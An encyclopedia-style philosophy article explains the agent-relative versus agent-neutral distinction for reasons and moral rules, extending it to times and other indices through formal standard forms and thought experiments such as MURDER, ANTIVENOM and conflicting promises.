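# Reasons relative to agents, times, patients, evaluators and other indices

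## What it means for a reason to be relative to an agent

In ethics, a reason is agent-relative when a person has it because of who they are. A mother has a reason to help her son that the neighbours lack, because he is her son. A reason is agent-neutral when it doesn't depend in this way on who has it. If a stranger's pain is bad, for example, anybody who could stop it has some reason to do so. Philosophers made this contrast precise by including a variable for the agent in the statement of the reason. Several have since asked whether the same method works for times, places, possible worlds, the people an act affects and the people who evaluate it. Each of these parameters is an index, a value that must be specified before a rule yields a definite aim. Philosophers have studied the agent index most closely.

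C. D. Broad came close to the distinction in 1942, when he contrasted egoism with "ethical neutralism", the view that everyone ought ultimately to aim at the same state of affairs. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), using the terms "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit coined "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in a 1979 article, and Nagel then adopted them. Hammerton (2017) gives this history in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* and adds that there is still no agreement on how best to define the distinction. Philosophers agree much more about which cases fall on which side.

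### Reasons, rules and variables

A reason, as used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of an agent's doing something. That aspirin would cure Anna's headache is a reason for Anna to take aspirin. A rule is general and covers every agent, as in "Each agent must not tell lies." Nagel connects reasons with rules in his 1979 lectures, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). He proposes that if something is a reason for one individual, the reason has a general form that applies to anyone else in comparable circumstances. He grants that this condition is strong and may not hold for every reason. Where it holds, one can write out the general form and look at how it mentions the agent.

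In the phrase "x is hungry", the letter x is a variable, a placeholder for a person, and the phrase is neither true nor false until somebody settles whom x stands for. Logicians call such a variable free. Adding "for every person x" in front binds the variable and makes the phrase a complete, though false, statement. Whether x is free therefore depends on how much of the sentence one considers, since x is free within "x is hungry" but bound in the longer sentence.

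Nagel's 1970 definition starts from the claim that every reason has the same form: whenever R holds of an event, every person p has a prima facie reason to promote that event. R is the feature that counts in favour of the event, and a prima facie reason is one that other reasons may outweigh. Promoting an event includes doing it, so one promotes a phone call by making it. The reason is agent-relative if the variable p occurs free in R, and agent-neutral if it does not.

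Michael Ridge, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, illustrates the definition with a call to a friend. The call would make the friend happy, and that is a reason to make it. But the general form of the reason could be either of these:

- Whoever p may be, if an event will make someone happy, p has reason to promote it.
- Whoever p may be, if an event will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote it.

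If "someone" is the right word, the caller would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom the call would please equally. If "p's friend" is right, the friendship itself matters, and the if-clause refers to the agent, p. The same phone call could be made for either reason, so nobody could tell which it was just by watching the caller.

Egoism and utilitarianism give the same contrast on a larger scale. In *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, Buckland's egoist principle says that for all x, if an act tends to benefit x, then x has reason to promote it. The utilitarian principle also begins "for all x", but its if-clause is about total utility and doesn't mention x. Egoism is agent-relative even though, like utilitarianism, it applies to everybody.

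A reason is agent-relative when it refers to the agent as more than the person who would perform the act, as "p's friend" does. Reasons that lack this further reference can still mention the agent. In Douglas Portmore's example, which Buckland discusses, Jane needs cheering up, and the fact that x's throwing her a surprise party would cheer her up is a reason for x to throw one. Buckland and Ridge both reply that this mention of x is trivial. Any reason for a person to act has to concern an act that the person can perform, so a reference of that kind cannot distinguish some reasons from others.

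In the 1979 lectures Nagel gave a simpler definition, on which a reason is agent-relative if its general form includes an "essential reference" to the person to whom it applies. Christine Korsgaard calls agent-relative reasons "personal property" and agent-neutral reasons "common property", though *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) attacks the distinction. None of these definitions settles whether there are any agent-relative reasons. Nagel argued in 1970 that every such reason must in the end give way to a neutral counterpart, but he dropped the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it.

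### Aims and pronouns

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, does not use the variable. He asks what a moral theory gives people to try to achieve, and he uses "aim" broadly. A theory that totally forbids five kinds of act gives each person the aim that he never acts in those ways. Some aims are ultimate, and others are instrumental, which means they serve an ultimate aim. Getting rich is an instrumental aim for anyone but a miser. (Hammerton calls instrumental aims "derived".) Parfit calls a theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

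His example is coercion. One theory might count coercion as bad and give everybody the same aim, that there be less of it. Another might give each person the aim that he himself does not coerce others. On the second theory, it would be wrong to coerce someone even if doing so would reduce the total amount of coercion.

Hammerton's *Relativized Rankings* (2020) refines the definition in two ways. First, it compares only agents' ultimate aims. Suppose that everyone ought to minimise lying, and that one person can best do so by punishing liars and another by rewarding honesty. Their derived aims differ, but the rule is neutral because their ultimate aim is the same. Second, it counts a rule as agent-neutral if people *can* read it as giving all agents the same aim, even if they can also read it as giving them different aims. For example, one can read the neutral rule that each agent must ensure,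 as best she can, that everyone is honest as giving Akira the aim that Akira ensures this and Mia the aim that Mia does. Every neutral rule can be reread in this way, but relative rules can't be reread as neutral. No reading of "Each agent must not tell lies" gives Akira and Mia a shared aim.

Everybody can have a reason to do the same kind of thing without having a reason in common. Buckland, setting out an argument of John Broome's, imagines a party with one beer left. Drinking it would benefit whoever drinks it, so every guest has a reason to drink it. But each guest's reason is to drink the beer themselves, so two guests who acted on their reasons would compete for it.

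The weak point in Parfit's definition is the word "aim". Portmore objects that moral theories sort acts into categories such as obligatory and permissible, and that it is unclear how to derive an aim from these categories. Suppose a theory makes it obligatory for Smith to give a tenth of his income to charity and admirable to give more. Is Smith's aim to give a tenth, or to give more than a tenth? Hammerton, who uses Parfit's definition constantly, concedes that talk of aims is at best a metaphor. The metaphor is still useful because it gives the right results in standard cases and a beginner can apply it.

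Philip Pettit's 1987 definition goes back to the wording of the reason but drops Nagel's general form. A reason is agent-relative if nobody can state it in full without "pronominal back-reference to the person for whom it is a reason". His examples are that the agent promised to do the act, that it is in his interest, and that it is to the advantage of his children. The *his* in the last two plays the same role as Nagel's p.

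Pronouns alone, however, don't determine whether a rule is agent-relative. "Each agent must not kill innocent people" is agent-relative but contains no pronoun. "Each agent must ensure that parents care for their children" contains "their" but is agent-neutral, since it gives everyone, including childless people, the same aim, that children have their parents' care. Hammerton thinks Pettit's definition misclassifies rules like the second. Pettit could perhaps reply that "their" refers to parents in general, and that his definition concerns only pronouns referring to the person who has the reason.

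### Killing one to stop two, and a single dose of antivenom

The distinction is important in ethics because two familiar parts of ordinary morality seem to be agent-relative. Deontic constraints prohibit some kind of act even when performing it is the only way to prevent others from performing more acts of that kind. Special duties require people to give priority to those with whom they have a special relationship, such as their children or friends, even if others would then do less for their own children or friends. Hammerton describes a case of each.

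In MURDER, Belle is in a rage and about to kill two innocent people. A bystander can stop her only by killing a third innocent person, whom she was not going to attack. Many people judge that this would be wrong, although one person would die instead of two. If the rule were that each agent must minimise the killing of innocent people, Belle and the bystander would share an aim, and the bystander would serve it by killing. For the killing to be wrong, the rule has to give the bystander the aim that the *bystander* does not kill, and Belle the aim that Belle does not. The constraint is agent-relative because these aims are different.

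In ANTIVENOM, a brown snake has bitten Kimbo's daughter and two other children, to whom he has no ties. He has one dose. His daughter needs all of it, and each of the others needs half. Many people think that he ought to save his daughter. A rule that gives each parent an aim about their own child supports this judgment. A neutral aim that parents look after their own children does not, because if Kimbo gives the antivenom to the other children's parents, two children will live because their parents treated them, whereas only one will if he keeps it. A person who cared equally about all instances of parental care would therefore give the dose away.

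Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya try to derive constraints from an aim that everyone shares. They suggest that killing to prevent further killings is a different kind of act from killing for other reasons, such as revenge, and that everyone could share the aim of minimising preventive killings first. In MURDER the bystander would be committing a preventive killing and Belle would not, so the shared aim forbids the bystander to act. Hammerton replies with a case in which both killings are vengeful. Someone can ensure either that she does not kill out of revenge or that another person does not. The constraint requires her to prevent her own killing first, but the shared aim is indifferent. Changing the aim to "that every agent ensures that she does not kill" would favour her own restraint. But Hammerton then has her choose between ensuring that she does not kill and ensuring that the other person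 ensures that *he* does not, and the amended aim is indifferent between these. Hammerton's reply seems right if one agrees that she must put her own non-killing first. Anyone who lacks that intuition does not need the agent-relative rule in these cases.

Intuitions about such cases are good evidence that ordinary morality is agent-relative, but they do not settle whether ordinary morality is correct. In Nagel's example, from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, a driver's friends are badly hurt in a car accident on a deserted winter road. The only other car belongs to an old woman who, frightened by his desperation, has locked herself in her bathroom. He could probably make her reveal where the keys are by twisting her small grandchild's arm. A twisted arm is a much smaller evil than the friends failing to reach a hospital. If only the size of the evils counted, there would be no dilemma,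 yet most people feel one. Nagel infers that there must be a special reason against doing such a thing. But he also says that he is not sure such reasons really exist, and that the best explanation he can find of them throws some doubt on their validity.

Nagel adds a group of agent-relative reasons, which he calls reasons of autonomy, that come from a person's own projects. If somebody has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. But if she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as her reason to be rid of a headache, while other people have very little reason to care whether she does. Reasons of autonomy limit what a person must do for the general good, unlike constraints, which limit what she may do for it.

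### Other senses of "relative"

Agent-relativity is unrelated to the idea that morality differs from one culture to another, or that right and wrong depend on who is judging. Sturgeon calls the latter view appraiser-relativism. On that view, one person could truly call what Hitler did wrong while another person, making the same judgement about the same facts, could be speaking falsely. Agent-relativity does not have this consequence. If Kimbo has a special reason to save his daughter, it is true that he has it no matter who is speaking, and the parents of the other two children can agree without giving up anything they believe about their own reasons.

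Nagel calls both kinds of reason objective, since people can understand both from outside the life of the person who has them. Suppose something is in Jones's interest and against Smith's. If everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest, Jones has reason to want it to happen and Smith has reason to want it not to. They are in conflict but have nothing to disagree about. Nagel treats cultural disagreement as a separate question, and he thinks it weak evidence against objective values, given how much people also disagree about scientific and social facts when strong interests are at stake. A single rule can involve both culture and agent-relativity. If the fact that an agent's culture demands something is a reason for her to do it, then, as Ridge points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reason is agent-relative because it refers to *her* culture. The rule is the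 same for people of every culture, though.

"Better relative to" also differs from "better for". Some philosophers extend agent-relativity from rules to values, and hold that an outcome can be better or worse relative to a particular person. Hammerton warns against reading this as a claim about the person's welfare. If a murderer will kill Azra and one other innocent person unless Azra kills a random innocent person herself, killing would be better *for* Azra, because she would live. Someone who accepts a constraint on killing can say that it would still be worse *relative to* Azra, meaning that it is the morally worse outcome from her position. This need not depend on what she wants or feels.

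### Where the definitions come apart

On egoism, utilitarianism and Kimbo's daughter, Nagel, Parfit and Pettit all agree. They disagree once one brings in certain views about what reasons are.

Nagel and Parfit both rely on general principles, but particularists deny that morality has to have any. They hold that a reason in one setting may not be a reason in another. For example, the fact that a call would please a friend is normally a reason to make it, but perhaps not if he would be taking pleasure in somebody's misfortune. Parfit said that an agent-neutral reason for one agent is a reason for any other agent who can serve the same end. For a particularist, something in the other agent's situation might always cancel the reason, so every reason would be agent-relative by Parfit's definition. Ridge's solution is to add an exception to the principle, so that the fact is a reason *unless*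 some other feature of the situation explains why it is not. One can then check the principle for the agent's variable as before.

Pettit's definition avoids that problem but faces another, about facts. Ridge imagines having a beer. The fact that a beer now would make *him* happy seems to be the same as the fact that a beer would make Michael Ridge happy at a particular minute in January 2005. If reasons are simply facts, then a name and a date can state the reason completely without a pronoun, and no reason is agent-relative. One can avoid this conclusion by holding that a reason is a fact together with a way of grasping it, or that some facts are irreducibly first-personal. Both positions are respectable, but a definition should not require anyone to accept one of them.

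The definitions diverge most awkwardly over constraints. Ridge classifies the fact that an act is a violent assault as an agent-neutral reason not to do it, because the principle refers to the agent only trivially, as the person whose act it is. By Parfit's definition the reason looks agent-relative, since it gives each person the aim that she commits no assaults. The difficulty doesn't show up in Nagel's 1970 pattern, where every reason is a reason to *promote* something, so a neutral reason against assault becomes a reason for everyone to prevent assaults by anyone. Ridge thinks the assumption that all reasons are reasons to promote something is too controversial to build into a definition. Buckland goes further and denies that agent-relativity can ground constraints. In 1991, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling had already applied the distinction to rules instead of reasons. They rewrite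 each rule as "for every x, x must ensure that [...]" and check whether x appears inside the brackets, as it does in a constraint on killing, "x does not kill innocent people".

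## A general definition with a variable for any index

McNaughton and Rawling (1991), in *Agent-relativity and the doing-happening distinction*, test rules by a method that extends easily from agents to other indices. In symbols, the form that they give to every moral requirement is:

(x)(x must ensure that [...])

The "(x)" at the front is a quantifier, short for "for every agent x", and the question is whether x turns up again inside the brackets. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, discusses ten rules, including these four:

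| Rule | Inside the brackets | Does x occur there? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent must not kill innocent people. | x does not kill innocent people | Yes |
| Each agent must minimise the killing of innocent people. | for every y, y does not kill innocent people | No |
| Each agent must care for her children. | for every y, if y is x's child, x cares for y | Yes |
| Each agent must ensure that parents care for their children. | for every y and z, if y is z's child, z cares for y | No |

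Substituting a person's name for x gives her aim. The rewriting also correctly classifies rules that we would misclassify by looking for pronouns. The prohibition on killing contains an x, although the English sentence has no pronoun. The "their" in the last rule becomes z, which ranges over all parents and is not tied to the agent.

McNaughton and Rawling therefore call a rule agent-relative if and only if the x that the front quantifier binds occurs ineliminably in the brackets. All other rules are agent-neutral.

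The definition needs the word "ineliminable" because anyone can add an x inside the brackets of any rule. "x must ensure that [nobody kills innocent people]" can be rewritten as "x must ensure that [x ensures that nobody kills innocent people]". The two mean the same, so the extra x tells us nothing about the rule. Douglas Portmore, quoted by Hammerton, gives a more exact test. A statement p refers essentially to x if there is no statement q, with x left out, such that for every x the world in which x ensures that q is the same as the world in which x ensures that p. "Nobody kills" can replace "x ensures that nobody kills". No statement that leaves x out can replace "x does not kill", because it would have to work for every agent, and one agent can refrain from killing in a world where another kills.

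The minimising rule is a less clear case. Some philosophers would translate it as "x must ensure that [x minimises the killing of innocent people]", which looks agent-relative. McNaughton and Rawling reply that the x inside the brackets can be eliminated too, because the sentence is equivalent to "x must ensure that [nobody kills innocent people]". Hammerton doubts that they are equivalent, as part of a larger complaint about the word "ensure".

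### The failed assassin and the crime-fighter

A translation has to keep the content of the original rule. Otherwise, finding an x in the translation does not explain why the original is agent-relative. Hammerton argues that "ensure" changes the content of prohibitions and of minimising rules.

Lee aims a rifle at the President's head and fires, expecting to kill him, but the President happens to turn his head and the bullet misses. Lee has not killed the President, but it would be odd to say that he *ensured* that he did not, since he was doing his best to kill him. Hammerton adds that he has not killed Napoléon, who died in 1821, and has never done anything to ensure this. So a person can obey "do not kill" without obeying "ensure that you do not kill".

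One could reply that the second rule is better, and that a good moral theory would contain it instead of the first. Hammerton takes no side on that. He argues that a definition of agent-relativity should be able to classify both rules, whichever is correct, without presupposing an answer to a moral question.

The translation of a minimising rule is more demanding than the rule itself, as the case of Clark Kent shows. He spends his life preventing killings. When two supervillains strike in different places at once and he can reach only one, he goes where he can save more people. He is minimising the killing of innocent people, but he has not ensured that nobody kills innocent people, since some die at the other location.

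McNaughton and Rawling reply that "must ensure" is short for a longer phrase, which includes "to the best of x's abilities", and Clark does prevent killings to the best of his abilities. John Skorupski objected that this qualification is supposed to apply to every rule. If it means that the agent must do as well as she can on the quantity in question, then "do not kill" becomes "minimise your own killings", which, unlike the original rule, would allow a person to kill once to avoid killing twice later. The definition therefore mistranslates minimising rules without the qualification and constraints with it. An agent can also minimise by accident. Lex Luthor might set out to kill people but blunder into doing what leads to the fewest killings, and so minimise killing without ensuring anything.

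Hammerton's repair keeps the brackets and lets the verb vary:

(x)(x must {verb} that [...])

For prohibitions he needs a verb that makes "x {verb}s that x does not kill" true exactly when x does not kill. "Makes it the case that" works for Lee, who did make it the case that he missed, by firing when he did. It fails for Napoléon, because it suggests that something Hammerton did caused Napoléon not to die at his hands. "Brings it about that" and "sees to it that" fail for the same reason. He settles on "acts such that". On his reading, someone acts such that something is the case when their acts or omissions are consistent with it, given the state of the world. Everything Hammerton does is consistent with his not killing Napoléon, and what Lee did was consistent with his not killing the President. The prohibition becomes "x must act such that [x does not kill innocent people]".

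For minimising rules his verb is "bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that", and the brackets contain "there is minimal killing of innocent people". Clark obeys the resulting rule, and so does Luthor in his lucky blunder. The minimising is now partly in the verb, so we no longer need to argue about an x inside the brackets. All ten of Hammerton's rules keep their usual classification.

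However, the choice of verb needs a limit, which Hammerton's definition does not state. Suppose a person "abstains that" p if nothing she does is enough by itself to make p false. Then "x must abstain that [nobody kills an innocent person]" forbids x to kill an innocent person but does not require her to stop anyone else from doing so. This amounts to the ordinary prohibition, but its brackets contain no x. If such verbs were allowed, x could be eliminated from the brackets in the standard example of an agent-relative rule. The verbs on Hammerton's list don't have this effect, because they concern only whether the state of affairs in the brackets comes about, or how close x can get to it, regardless of whose conduct stands in the way. Restricting the form to verbs of that kind seems enough to save the test.

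### Adding a time, and then any index

Hammerton's phrase "act such that" also affects when an agent does wrong. Hammerton imagines a bride who has promised to be at her wedding at midday and who boards a plane at 11.30 to escape it. By the ordinary rule against breaking promises, she does wrong at midday, when the promise falls due. But by the rule "x must act such that [x breaks no promise]", she does wrong at 11.30, because boarding the plane is inconsistent with being at the wedding. To make the two rules agree, he adds the moment to the second, so that what an agent does at a given moment must be consistent with her breaking no promise at that moment.

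This requires a second variable, t, which ranges over moments, and a longer standard form:

(x)(t)(x must at t {verb} that [...])

In the prohibition on promise-breaking, the verb is still "act such that", and the brackets now contain "x does not break a promise at t". Since t occurs in the brackets, the rule is time-relative. It gives the same person different aims on Monday and Tuesday. The rule that each agent must minimise her own promise-breaking over her whole life becomes "x must at t bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that [there is minimal promise-breaking by x]". Here t occurs only outside the brackets, so the rule is time-neutral. Adding "at t" outside the brackets doesn't change what this rule requires, because it already applies at every moment when one acts. Every rule can therefore be written in the longer form, including rules that have nothing to do with time.

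Nothing in this procedure depends on the variable's standing for a person or a moment. The general definition is:

*A rule is relative to an index if and only if, when the rule is in standard form, the variable that the outer quantifier over that index binds occurs ineliminably in the brackets. Otherwise the rule is neutral about that index.*

An outer quantifier ranges over the positions to which a rule is addressed. Such a position includes an agent and a time, and might also include a place or a possible world. It does not include the people an act affects, for whom Hammerton has a separate formula.

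Hammerton extends the classification from rules to whole theories. A theory is agent-neutral if all its rules are agent-neutral, and agent-relative if any of them is agent-relative. The definitions are asymmetric because almost everyone accepts some agent-neutral rules, such as a duty to help people in need, and the disagreement is over whether there are any agent-relative ones. The same convention works for time and other indices.

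### Outer variables, inner variables and names

A rule can single out one person for special treatment and still be agent-neutral. Hammerton's example is "Each agent must ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader." The brackets contain "for every y, y is not disloyal to the Supreme Leader". The rule is extremely partial to one man, but it gives everyone the same aim, including him.

Buckland (2016), in *Normative Reasons Qua Facts and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, makes the same point about reasons. Suppose Jamie Buckland's daughter is in danger and he asks what reason he has to help her. He might give any of three general answers:

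- The act will prolong the life of x's child, where x is whoever has the reason.
- The act will prolong the life of Jamie Buckland's child.
- The act will prolong the life of someone's child.

Only "x's child" makes the reason agent-relative, since it gives each parent a reason to help his or her own child. "Jamie Buckland's child" gives everybody a reason to help one particular girl. "Someone's child" contains a hidden variable, as in "there is a z such that the act will prolong the life of z's child", but a quantifier inside the statement binds z, so z has no link to the person who has the reason. Buckland may act on the reason that contains his name, but it is still agent-neutral, because it applies to him as it does to everybody else, and he could accept it without knowing that he is Jamie Buckland.

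A rule containing a name and a rule containing an outer variable can also lead to the same behaviour by coincidence. Hammerton considers a rule that permits people not to maximise general wellbeing when doing so would seriously damage the Supreme Leader's interests. If Mark is devoted to the Leader, the rule lets him favour something he cares about. It would no longer do so if he lost his devotion, whereas a permission to protect *one's own* interests would cover whatever he came to care about next.

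The same three-way distinction applies to time. "x breaks no promise at t" is time-relative because t is an outer variable. "There is no moment at which x breaks a promise" is time-neutral because its time variable is bound inside the brackets. "x breaks no promise on 1 January 2030" is also time-neutral because the date names a particular time.

A title can work as a name or as a description. If "the Supreme Leader" means a particular man, the loyalty rule is neutral about times as well as agents. If it means whoever is in power when the agent acts, the brackets contain "the person who leads at t", and the rule is time-relative. People would then have to ensure loyalty to one man this year and perhaps to his rival the next. The wording is the same on both readings, so one has to decide which is meant before applying the test.

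### Counting the combinations

A rule is either relative to a given index or neutral about it. With agents alone, that makes two kinds of rule. Adding time splits each kind in two, which makes four, and here is one example of what the brackets might contain for each:

- there is minimal promise-breaking (neutral about both)
- there is minimal promise-breaking by x (relative to agents only)
- nobody breaks a promise at t (relative to times only)
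- x breaks no promise at t (relative to both)

Each further index doubles the number of combinations, so n indices allow 2 to the power n. Hammerton adds the people affected to agents and times, and gives an example of each of the eight combinations that result. The count includes every kind of rule one can state, whether or not it is plausible.

The calculation also assumes that the indices are independent, so that whether a rule is relative to one never determines whether it is relative to another. Suppose somebody added an index for the agent's mother. Who the agent is determines who her mother is, so "the mother" in the brackets always amounts to "x's mother". A rule could not then be relative to the mother but neutral about the agent, which leaves only three of the four combinations. A new index adds to the variety of rules only if its value can change while the others stay the same.

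### Whether every reason is relative because it belongs to someone

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2008), in *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, argues that the distinction breaks down when applied to reasons. Every reason is a reason *for someone* to do something. He thinks a fact can be a reason for x only if something about the fact concerns x, since otherwise nothing would explain why it is a reason for x. He concludes that every reason refers to the person who has it, so there are no agent-neutral reasons. If a man's daughter is drowning, it is clear what makes this a reason for him, but if the fact is just that a person is drowning, Rønnow-Rasmussen cannot find anything in it that makes it a reason for a particular passer-by.

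If this argument worked, a similar one would make every requirement time-relative, since every requirement applies to someone at some time. The general definition would then put all rules in one class and be useless.

Buckland replies that "for x" belongs to what the reason requires and not to the fact that is the reason. He writes out both cases in full:

- For all x and y, that x's daughter y is drowning is a reason for x to help y.
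- For all x and y, that a person y is drowning is a reason for x to help y.

Both sentences mention x at the end, as the one who is to help, but only the sentence about the daughter also mentions x in stating the fact. The second fact is a reason for the passer-by because she is one of the people who can help, and it is a reason for all of them. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this sort of answer, arguing that the number of people who have a reason is no part of what makes it a reason. That is true, but Buckland can agree. A speed limit applies to a driver because she is on the road, and the limit does not have to be about her. Rønnow-Rasmussen's argument assumes that reasons differ from speed limits in this respect, and people who believe in agent-neutral reasons have no cause to accept that.

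The English phrase "a reason for someone to do something" makes the premise look more obvious than it is. Finlay (2012) points out in *Explaining Reasons* that "someone" can refer either to the person who has the reason or to the person who features in the action. The need to deter killers may be a reason for murderers to be punished, but it isn't a reason that murderers *have*.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also argues from ability. If people can have a reason to do only what they are able to do, then a full statement of any reason will include the fact that x is able to act, and so will mention x. For rules, the reply depends on the position of the ability condition. Hammerton considers a version of the rule about parental care that binds an agent only when she is able to follow it and has the opportunity. The condition refers to the agent, but in the standard form it comes before "must", outside the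 brackets, so the rule is still agent-neutral. There is an independent reason to put it there, since a person could comply with the rule "x must ensure that [if x is able to help, parents care for their children]" by making herself unable to help.

Jonathan Dancy's distinction between favourers and enablers plays a similar role for reasons. My having promised to do something favours my doing it, while my being able to do it merely *enables* the promise to count. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers this the most promising defence of agent-neutral reasons, but he has two doubts. Which facts we call favourers may depend only on what we want to emphasise. There may also be complete reasons, made up of all the relevant facts at a given time, to which each fact contributes equally, so that none is a mere enabler. Buckland objects that nobody could know such a reason or act on it. If it included the state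 of the whole world at that moment, a person's reason to rescue a drowning child would include the fact that a cat in Canada is eating smoked salmon. If it includes only relevant facts, Buckland thinks, we return to particular features that count in favour of the act.

The dispute over complete reasons does not affect the definition for rules, and Rønnow-Rasmussen says that his worry does not apply to McNaughton and Rawling's way of drawing the distinction. But conditions outside the brackets need a limit, as verbs do. Consider "For every x and y, if y is x's friend, x must bring it about that [y is happy]." The brackets contain no x, yet the rule gives people with different friends different aims. Hammerton avoids the problem by putting friendship inside the brackets in his own version of a rule about friends. The general principle would be that a condition outside the brackets may decide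 whether a requirement applies to someone, but anything that helps to decide *what* she must achieve belongs inside.

A last objection, which Buckland takes from Rønnow-Rasmussen's later work, is that the distinction concerns only how we describe the world. If Rønnow-Rasmussen's dog Buster is drowning, "Buster is drowning" and "My dog is drowning" report the same event, and he cannot see how one could be a stronger reason than the other. Buckland answers that a formal distinction was never meant to determine how strong a reason is. William Godwin argued in the eighteenth century that there was no magic in the pronoun "my", while Bernard Williams thought that the pronoun mattered a great deal. They disagree about whether agent-relative reasons carry any weight, which they can do only if they can already tell which reasons are agent-relative.

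## Reasons that change with time

A constraint on breaking promises can apply to the present moment or to a person's whole life. In canonical form both versions begin "for all agents x and times t", and they continue differently:

- "At each moment, break no promise at that moment" continues: x must at t act such that [x breaks no promise at t].
- "Minimise your promise-breaking overall" continues: x must at t bring it about, as far as x can, that [x's promise-breaking is minimal].

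Only the first rule has t in its brackets, so only it is time-relative. Hammerton's thesis accidentally swaps the labels of the two formulas, so it calls the first "moment-neutral". Both rules are agent-relative, since each gives a person a special concern with her own promises.

The two rules conflict when someone has promised too much. In Hammerton's example, Sita has made comparable promises to three colleagues. Her promise to Chang is due now, and her promises to Ash and Bart are due tomorrow. If she keeps her promise to Chang, she won't be able to keep the other two. The time-relative rule requires her to keep her promise to Chang, even though she will then break the other two. The time-neutral rule requires her to break it, because she will then break only one promise.

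### One killing now or several later

The same choice is much more disturbing when the constraint is on killing. Hammerton imagines a man, Raskolnikov, whose mind is gradually giving way to homicidal thoughts. He correctly judges that he will kill several people in the next few days unless he kills one person now. Perhaps the one killing would send him straight to prison, or satisfy the urge. He will break the constraint whatever he does, but he still has to decide what to do today.

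On one view he ought to kill the one. The constraint gives him the aim of not killing, and since he can't fully achieve it, he should come as close as he can. Douglas Portmore defends this view, as does *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (Lopez, Zamzow, Gill and Nichols 2009). On the other view he must not kill now. If he may not kill an innocent person to stop somebody else from murdering several, it is hard to see why he may kill one to stop his future self. Frances Kamm, Jennie Louise and Richard Brook hold this view.

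Johnson (2019) argues in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that constraints are relative to both agents and times. The better-known paradox of deontology is about other people's killings. If killing is so bad, why is it wrong to kill one person to prevent others from killing five? Many philosophers answer that constraints give each agent a reason not to kill, and give nobody a reason to minimise killing in general. Johnson points out that this answer does not settle whether someone may kill one person to prevent *herself* from killing five. She rejects the view that people may break a constraint to minimise their own violations of it.

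Opponents of minimising also object that a man who would kill a stranger to prevent his own murders, but not to prevent anyone else's, seems to care too much about his own moral record and too little about the stranger. Portmore answers that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. That seems a fair reply to the charge of self-indulgence, since anyone who accepts agent-relative constraints already thinks that a person should be especially concerned with her own conduct. But it explains only why Raskolnikov should care more about his own future murders than about someone else's, not why a stranger should have to die to prevent them.

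Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, tries to answer that question while still explaining constraints by something about the agent. He argues that she may not minimise her own violations because of her relation to each of her would-be victims. Kamm instead uses such cases to argue that constraints come from the victim's inviolability. If either is right that the agent may not minimise her own violations, the constraint on killing is time-relative, whatever justifies it, because it gives Raskolnikov one aim today and another tomorrow.

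Kamm's best-known example concerns a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He can now save them only by shooting a sixth person and putting the body over the bomb. Most people think he must not. Yet a rule that he minimise his own killings seems to require it, since he would kill one person instead of five. Portmore replies that the rule should be about treating people merely as means, which he thinks is what the constraint forbids. The man already treated the five that way when he planted the bomb. Nothing he does now can undo that, and shooting the sixth person would add another instance. On this reply, even a time-neutral constraint forbids the shooting. Some will find the reply hard to accept, because it counts the bomber's wrongs by what he did to the five and ignores whether they live.

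Raskolnikov has not yet done anything to his later victims, so the reply does not cover him. But his case raises a different difficulty. If he could spare today's victim and also refrain from killing later, he should do both, so the example needs a man who can now prevent his later killings only by killing today. The more firmly one stipulates this, the more the later killings resemble a disease rather than free acts that he must answer for. Portmore doubts that anyone can construct such a case in which all the killings are equally free. Intuitions about Raskolnikov may therefore be partly about diminished responsibility.

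### Promises that fall due on different days

Conflicts between promises are easier to imagine and involve no strange psychology. Lopez and her colleagues describe Joe, who has promised to help three neighbours, Mark, Bill and Frank, move house in the same week, but finds that he can help only Mark or only Bill and Frank. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark. Now suppose that David, not Joe, made the promises to Bill and Frank, and that Joe could enable David to keep them by breaking his own promise to Mark. Here it seems that Joe should keep his promise. Portmore takes the two judgments together to show that a person should put minimising his own promise-breaking over his lifetime ahead of minimising other people's.

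The pair of cases is good evidence that the constraint is agent-relative, but weaker evidence that it is time-neutral, because the description doesn't specify who moves first. If Mark moves last, a rule requiring Joe to keep each promise as it falls due would lead him to help Bill, then Frank, and then let Mark down. If all three move on the same morning, and Joe's rule is to break as few promises as possible at each moment, he should again help Bill and Frank. These rules differ from a time-neutral one only if Mark moves first. Under the time-neutral rule, Joe would then have to let Mark down on Monday to keep promises due on Wednesday and Friday. Many people might still say that he should, but the example does not require them to consider this case.

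Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, sets out how each side might argue about cases of this kind. People who favour minimising can say that fewer people are wronged if Joe breaks one promise, and that Mark's promise should not count for more than Frank's merely because Mark is moving on an earlier day. Their opponents can say that at every moment Joe still owes people whatever promises he can keep, and that he would be using Mark, and the commitment he owes to Mark, as a means of keeping other promises. They can also object that minimising is partial. Its supporters agree that Joe may not let Mark down so that more promises are kept in general, so it looks self-centred to let him do it to keep more of his own.

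The "means" argument fits Raskolnikov better than Joe. Raskolnikov would kill his victim as a means of stopping himself, whereas Joe needs nothing from Mark, who is just one of three people competing for his limited time. If that difference explains why minimising seems more acceptable in Joe's case, then our judgments about the two examples depend more on how a victim is treated than on when the violation happens. Hammerton suspects that people who accept a constraint on promise-breaking will disagree about these cases, but that many of them will favour minimising if all the promises are to the same person.

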